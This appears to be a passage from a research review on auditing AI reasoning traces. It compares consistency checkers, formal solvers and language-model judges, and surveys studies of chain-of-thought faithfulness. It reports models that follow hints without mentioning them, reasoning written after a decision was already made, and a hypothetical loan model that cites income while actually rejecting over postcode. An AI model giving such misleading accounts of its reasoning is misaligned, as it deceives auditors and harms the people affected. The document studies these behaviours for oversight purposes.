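| Type of question | Traces that passed | Traces that passed without added premises | Correct answers among passes | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial rule puzzles | 45.2% | 3.3% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 2.9% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| US tax law | 15.2% | 0.6% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

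Traces that passed were more likely to have correct answers, although the difference was only three points on biomedical questions. Answer accuracy does not directly measure whether the system judged the reasoning correctly, because an answer can be correct even when the reasoning does not support it.

The second column shows how much ordinary reasoning leaves unstated. The language model has to add the missing premises, but doing so can also repair a bad argument. If a loan trace reads "The applicant has just changed jobs, so reject", the model could add the premise that banks should reject people who have just changed jobs. A separate judge reviews the added premises, and on tax law it accepted 83.9% of those drawn from common sense. An auditor should read the added premises, because a pass means only that the conclusion follows if those premises are true.

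*LogicTrack* runs the check while the model is still writing. For each step, the model has to list the context, any unstated assumptions and the conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into formulas for the solver Z3. If a step's score is too low, the model gets feedback and rewrites the step. After two failed attempts, the system keeps the best version and moves on.

This raised average accuracy across eight sets of questions for all seven models tested, by 0.2 to 7.8 points. The share of unverified steps also fell for every model, from 37% to 19% for GPT-4o-mini. The drop in unverified steps is less informative, since the system rewrites steps specifically to pass the check.

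Steps that fail verification are often correct. On one set of artificial logic puzzles, a small version of Gemini 2.5 answered 99% of questions correctly without the system's help, yet 64% of its steps failed verification. GPT-5-nano answered every question correctly, and only 11% of its steps failed. An auditor who counted every unverified step as an error would be measuring how easily a model's writing translates into a form the system can check, more than how well the model reasons.

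### Errors in translation

A solver guarantees only that its result follows from the formulas it receives. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) shows that a translation into formulas can turn "greater than" into "less than" and still produce the same solver result as a correct translation, so the result alone does not reveal the mistake. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists smaller errors, such as writing "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, which a solver treats as unrelated.

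Other errors change the argument. The categories in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) include reversed conditionals, lost negations, and premises that the translator invents or omits. Suppose the translator changed the bank's policy of approving everyone who meets both conditions to "everyone the bank approves meets both conditions". The trace would then entail neither verdict, and the system would flag a sound approval.

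For an audit, the worst translation error is silently correcting the reasoning. *FaithformBench* (2026) points out that a faithful translation must preserve invalid steps too. *LeanSide* (2026) gives evidence that these are harder to preserve than valid ones. It translates students' written proofs into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the formula would not compile until it was fixed. The translator fixed it despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

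One safeguard is to translate the formulas back into words. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) does this, turns the new text into formulas again, and uses a solver to test whether the two sets of formulas are equivalent. A difference shows that meaning was lost, and the method also tries to find the stage responsible. But the test could miss a mistake in the first translation. If "greater" has become "less", an accurate translation back into words will also contain "less", and the two sets of formulas will match. Someone still has to compare the new text with the original trace to catch this kind of mistake.

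### Cost, coverage and cascades

The methods fail in different ways, as this comparison shows:

| Method | Cost | What it can check | What it tends to miss | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based reader | Almost nothing | Explanations in standard terms | Findings that contradict the named verdict | Unusual wording |
| Entailment checker | Very low | Any text that fits its input | Retracted conclusions, missing evidence | Verdicts that need several sentences |
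| Decision model | 2 to 21 cents per 1,000 short texts | Any text that fits its input | Subtle contradictions | Relatively few in the test on chains |
| Language-model judge | $2.72 per 1,000 short texts for GPT-6 Sol | Almost any text | Incomplete reasoning, subtle contradictions | Sound steps in a long chain |
| Formal solver | Several language-model calls for each step | Reasoning that translates into logic | Errors that the translator repairs | Unstated premises, failed translations |

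A cascade uses a cheap method first and a more expensive or different one only where needed. Liu and colleagues tested cascades of three decision models in which each model passed the cases it was least confident about to the next. On factual errors and conflicts with a source, the best cascades matched or beat GPT-6 Sol at 1% to 3% of its cost. On logical inconsistency, the best arrangement was Decider alone, with no cases passed on, and it scored 3.9 points below GPT-6 Sol.

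Shared errors are one likely reason. Of the logical cases that at least one of Decider and GPT-6 Sol got wrong, both got half wrong, compared with only 13% for conflicts with a source. The models' confidence was also less useful for telling which logical cases needed a second opinion.

Another kind of cascade sends only flagged cases to the second judge. Suppose 100 of 10,000 loan decisions are inconsistent. A checker that takes little compute catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the others, while a better judge catches 80% and wrongly flags 5%.

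| Arrangement | Cases the judge reads | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 10,000 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Cascade, if the two make unrelated errors | 2,070 | 72 | 99 | 42% |
| Cascade, if they make the same errors | 2,070 | 80 | 495 | 14% |

The cascade cuts the judge's workload by about four fifths in both cases, but it makes the flags more reliable only if the two methods make different errors. A language-model judge followed by a formal solver is therefore more promising than two similar judges, although none of these studies tested that combination on verdicts.

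A bank is well placed to try it because its policy is the same in every case. A person can translate the policy into logic once and check it carefully, so the language model only has to translate the facts in each trace and the verdict.

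## What does a passed check show about the model?

Suppose a model rejects a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but writes in its trace that the applicant's income is below the bank's required minimum. The verdict follows from the trace, so even a perfect consistency checker would pass it, and the auditor would not learn that the postcode caused the rejection.

A failed check tells us more about the model than a passed one. If a model really decided for the reasons in its trace, those reasons should support the verdict, so a clear mismatch shows that we can't treat the trace, as written, as the grounds for the verdict. When the two match, the model may still have written the reasoning to fit a verdict it had already reached, as with the explanations InstructGPT wrote after answering in Ye and Durrett's study.

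A trace can influence the verdict even when the two do not match. In an example from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) planted a mistake in a model's solution to a percentage problem. The model continued from the mistake and arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, then chose 4.67% instead of its original answer, 7.2%. A checker should flag this verdict because it does not match the 6% in the trace, but the altered trace clearly changed the answer.

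### Hints that models use but do not mention

Researchers can test whether a trace leaves out a real influence by adding one to the prompt. They ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option B, and keep the cases where the hint changed the answer to B. They then check whether the hint appears in the trace.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two influential experiments of this kind. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models hints, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models, now long outdated, followed the hints without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace isn't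 necessarily complete.

Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints that influence their answers. Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions. The share of reasoning traces that acknowledged an influential hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user did. These rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

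A consistency check cannot distinguish traces that mention a hint from traces that do not. "The expert favours B, so the answer is B" supports the verdict "B", and so does an invented scientific argument for B with no mention of the expert. A trace fails the check only when the model argues for another option and then follows the hint anyway.

### Reasoning that comes after the decision

Other experiments test whether the answer depends on the trace at all. Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. In a second test, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same in both tests, the model had probably settled on it already.

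The table shows four of their eight sets of questions. The last two columns show how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over the places where they cut or altered the trace. A value of 0 means the answer never differed.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Change after cutting | Change after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
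| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model, which is very old, hardly needed its reasoning on the school science questions. Its reasoning on such a question could be sound, support the answer and pass any consistency check without having affected the answer. Lanham and colleagues add that reasoning written after the decision can still describe the decision accurately, so these tests do not show whether the reasoning is causally faithful.

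Boppana and colleagues found a similar pattern in much larger models. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations partway through the trace. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probes could predict the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B well before a reader could tell from the text. On difficult science questions, predictions from the activations and from the text improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that it was working out the answer as it wrote. GPT-OSS still showed a gap on these questions, but a smaller one than on MMLU.

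Changes of mind in the text were often genuine. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where probes also detected large shifts in the model's internal preference.

### Why most of these traces would pass

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared models' written reasoning with their internal state at each step. They tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of reasoning questions. They used each model's activations to estimate the probability it gave to the correct answer, and counted the model as committed to that answer if the estimate exceeded 0.3. They then checked whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text.

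The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. The researchers sorted 168,302 mismatch events into five overlapping categories:

| Category | What happens | Share of events |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated steps | The signals disagree, and the internal one barely changes | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The internal signal jumps, but the text does not reflect the change | 19.9% |
| Contradictory states | The internal signal strongly disagrees with the text | 15.5% |
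| Silent error correction | The signals disagree for a while, then agree again without comment | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | The internal signal settles at least two steps before the text states the answer | 1.4% |

Li and colleagues think that in the largest category, the model has settled on an answer but keeps writing plausible steps. In one case, a model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.97 from the first step, then wrote ten more steps calculating the average speeds of five runners. Every calculation was right and led to the answer, so an entailment checker should pass this trace.

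Two experiments support the interpretation. Cutting the trace at a confabulated step gave a correct answer 7.8 percentage points more often than cutting it at a random step. Replacing the text of such a step with text from another trace hardly changed accuracy, while replacing text elsewhere lowered it by about two points. But cutting at these steps was not clearly better than cutting at nearby ones on the difficult mathematics and science questions.

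The 58% figure probably overestimates how often models keep writing after they have decided. The rule for this category requires only that the two signals disagree and the internal one stays flat, so it also counts steps where the correct answer has appeared in the text but the model's internal probability for it remains low. The internal signal also tracks the correct answer instead of the model's final answer, which makes it unreliable for traces that end in a wrong answer.

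An entailment check compares the text with the verdict. The 15.5% in the "contradictory states" category are conflicts between the text and the internal signal, so the study does not show that an entailment check would catch them. In one example, the internal signal pointed to option B while the text supported C. The check passes if the model then answers C, and should flag a mismatch if it answers B.

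An entailment check may therefore catch only a small part of causal unfaithfulness, even if it never makes a mistake. Take a hypothetical set of 1,000 traces in which 300 misrepresent how the model decided, but only 30 of those conflict with the verdict. A perfect checker flags the 30 and passes the other 970, of which 270 are still misleading. A pass lowers the chance that a trace is misleading only from 30% to about 28%. None of the studies measured the real proportion.

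### Human labels for faithfulness

Detecting unfaithful traces one at a time requires labelled examples, which are hard to make because nobody can observe a model's full decision process. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label traces from four models on questions about logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. The experts looked for signs that a model had justified an answer after choosing it, or that its reasoning had gaps or reversals.

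| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The experts judged the trace unfaithful for almost a quarter of the correct answers and faithful for almost half of the wrong ones.

The researchers then compared eleven detection methods, including two baselines. The table shows their F1 scores, averaged over the four sets of questions. A dash means the method had no result, because it needs probabilities that the closed models did not supply.

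| Method | How it works | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful-Judge | A language model judges the whole trace | 72 | 52 |
| Step-Judge | A language model looks for errors in each step | 64 | 45 |
| Adding mistakes | Insert an error and see if the answer changes | 52 | 38 |
| Answer tracing | Follow the answer's probability through the trace | 47 | – |
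| Early answering | Cut the trace short | 45 | 37 |
| Random guessing | Baseline | 40 | 25 |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the steps | 39 | 40 |
| Option shuffling | Reorder the answer options | 38 | 30 |
| Information gain | Measure how much the question affects the trace's probability | 38 | – |
| Removing steps | Delete part of the trace | 37 | 35 |
| Perplexity | Baseline that scores how fluent the sentences are | 37 | – |

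The judges did best, but they had an advantage. Like the experts, they read only the question, the trace and the answer, and the prompt for judging faithfulness describes much the same warning signs as the experts' instructions. Their scores therefore show that they can find what the experts looked for in the text. The methods that altered the trace tested its influence more directly, so their disagreement with the experts may partly reflect errors in the labels. (Much of the drop in the last column comes from the lower share of unfaithful traces, which reduces F1 even for guessing.)

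At least one of the experts' labels is doubtful. A model had to say what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, concluded that it did not stand for anything, and chose that option. The experts labeled the trace unfaithful, saying that the model overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. But the trace contains no such reversal, and the reasoning supports the verdict.

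The experts' labels also cover some inconsistencies between reasoning and verdict. Skipped steps were the most common fault, at about a quarter of the total, and unexplained reversals were another. A consistency checker could detect some of these, but it would probably pass a well-argued trace that the experts suspected was written after the verdict.

### Detectors that use internal states

Some newer detectors compare a model's written reasoning with its activations. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) maps the computation behind each sentence and measures how far that map differs from a map of the written reasoning. It reports better results than earlier methods on *FaithCoT-Bench*.

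Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, present another such detector, VERITAS. It works like this:

1. A model reads a question and a finished trace while the researchers record its activations.
2. A technique called the Jacobian lens translates the activations into words that the model is inclined to produce.
3. The researchers compare faithful and unfaithful traces for the same questions to find the words that best separate them.
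4. A simple classifier learns to predict the label from how strongly these words register in each layer and at each stage of the trace.

VERITAS was tested on the four parts of *FaithCoT-Bench* and on BonaFide, a collection of traces in which a model followed a misleading hint. The table compares its balanced accuracy, with Qwen3 reading the traces, to that of a language-model judge.

| Dataset | Language-model judge | VERITAS |
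|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 0.581 | 0.852 |
| AQuA | 0.673 | 0.765 |
| LogiQA | 0.606 | 0.719 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.571 | 0.768 |
| HLE-Bio | 0.444 | 0.641 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.749 |

Consistency checkers may still be good at their own task, because the labels behind these results measure something else. In BonaFide, a trace counts as faithful only if the model acknowledges relying on the hint. If every trace in the collection argued well for its answer, a perfect consistency checker would pass them all and have a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The judge did not check consistency either. For BonaFide, the researchers asked it whether the model had disclosed the hint's influence. For the other datasets, they asked whether the trace was a causally faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

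The comparison also favoured VERITAS. Its classifier was trained on the labels, whereas the judge was a small model with 7 billion parameters that had no such training and had to answer without reasoning first. Wang and colleagues reported the combination of features with the highest balanced accuracy, which may make the VERITAS scores somewhat too high.

The "internal states" here are those of Qwen3, which did not write the *FaithCoT-Bench* traces. It only read them afterwards, so its activations cannot show what happened inside the models that wrote them. Any clue that VERITAS found in those traces must have been present in the text in some form, even if the small judge missed it. The results therefore suggest that a trained classifier can extract more from a text than a small, untrained judge can. They are weaker evidence that text alone is insufficient.

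### The case for checking the text anyway

A trace that doesn't mention a hint may still contain reasoning that the answer depends on. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short explanation of a complicated computation has to leave things out. In their experiments with three small models, at least 80% of the traces failed the hint test. But when they tested whether the answers in the failed traces depended on the written reasoning, many traces passed, more than half for some models.

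Researchers also found that a hint can influence the verdict by changing the model's reasoning, even when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. In the loan example, the postcode might lead the model to judge the applicant's income more harshly and therefore reject the application. The written reason would be a real cause of the verdict, but the auditor would still want to know about the postcode.

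Zaman and Srivastava then generated many traces for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for one model, but below 50% for the other two. Generating more traces helped little when the hint was in the metadata or marked by black squares. An auditor usually has only the trace that came with the decision, and so wouldn't see a hint that was mentioned only in another trace.

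A passed check is more informative when a model needs to write out its reasoning to find the answer. On difficult problems, the written steps are more likely to have affected the verdict, so it matters more whether they support it. A routine loan decision is probably closer to an easy problem, because a capable model could make it without writing anything.

Tests of causal faithfulness also require more from an auditor than a consistency check does. Lanham and colleagues had to rerun the model with altered reasoning. Boppana and colleagues needed the model's activations, as did Li and colleagues. VERITAS can use a different model to read saved traces, but it first needs examples labeled for faithfulness. A consistency check needs neither access to the model nor faithfulness labels, and it tests a condition that any trustworthy explanation must meet.
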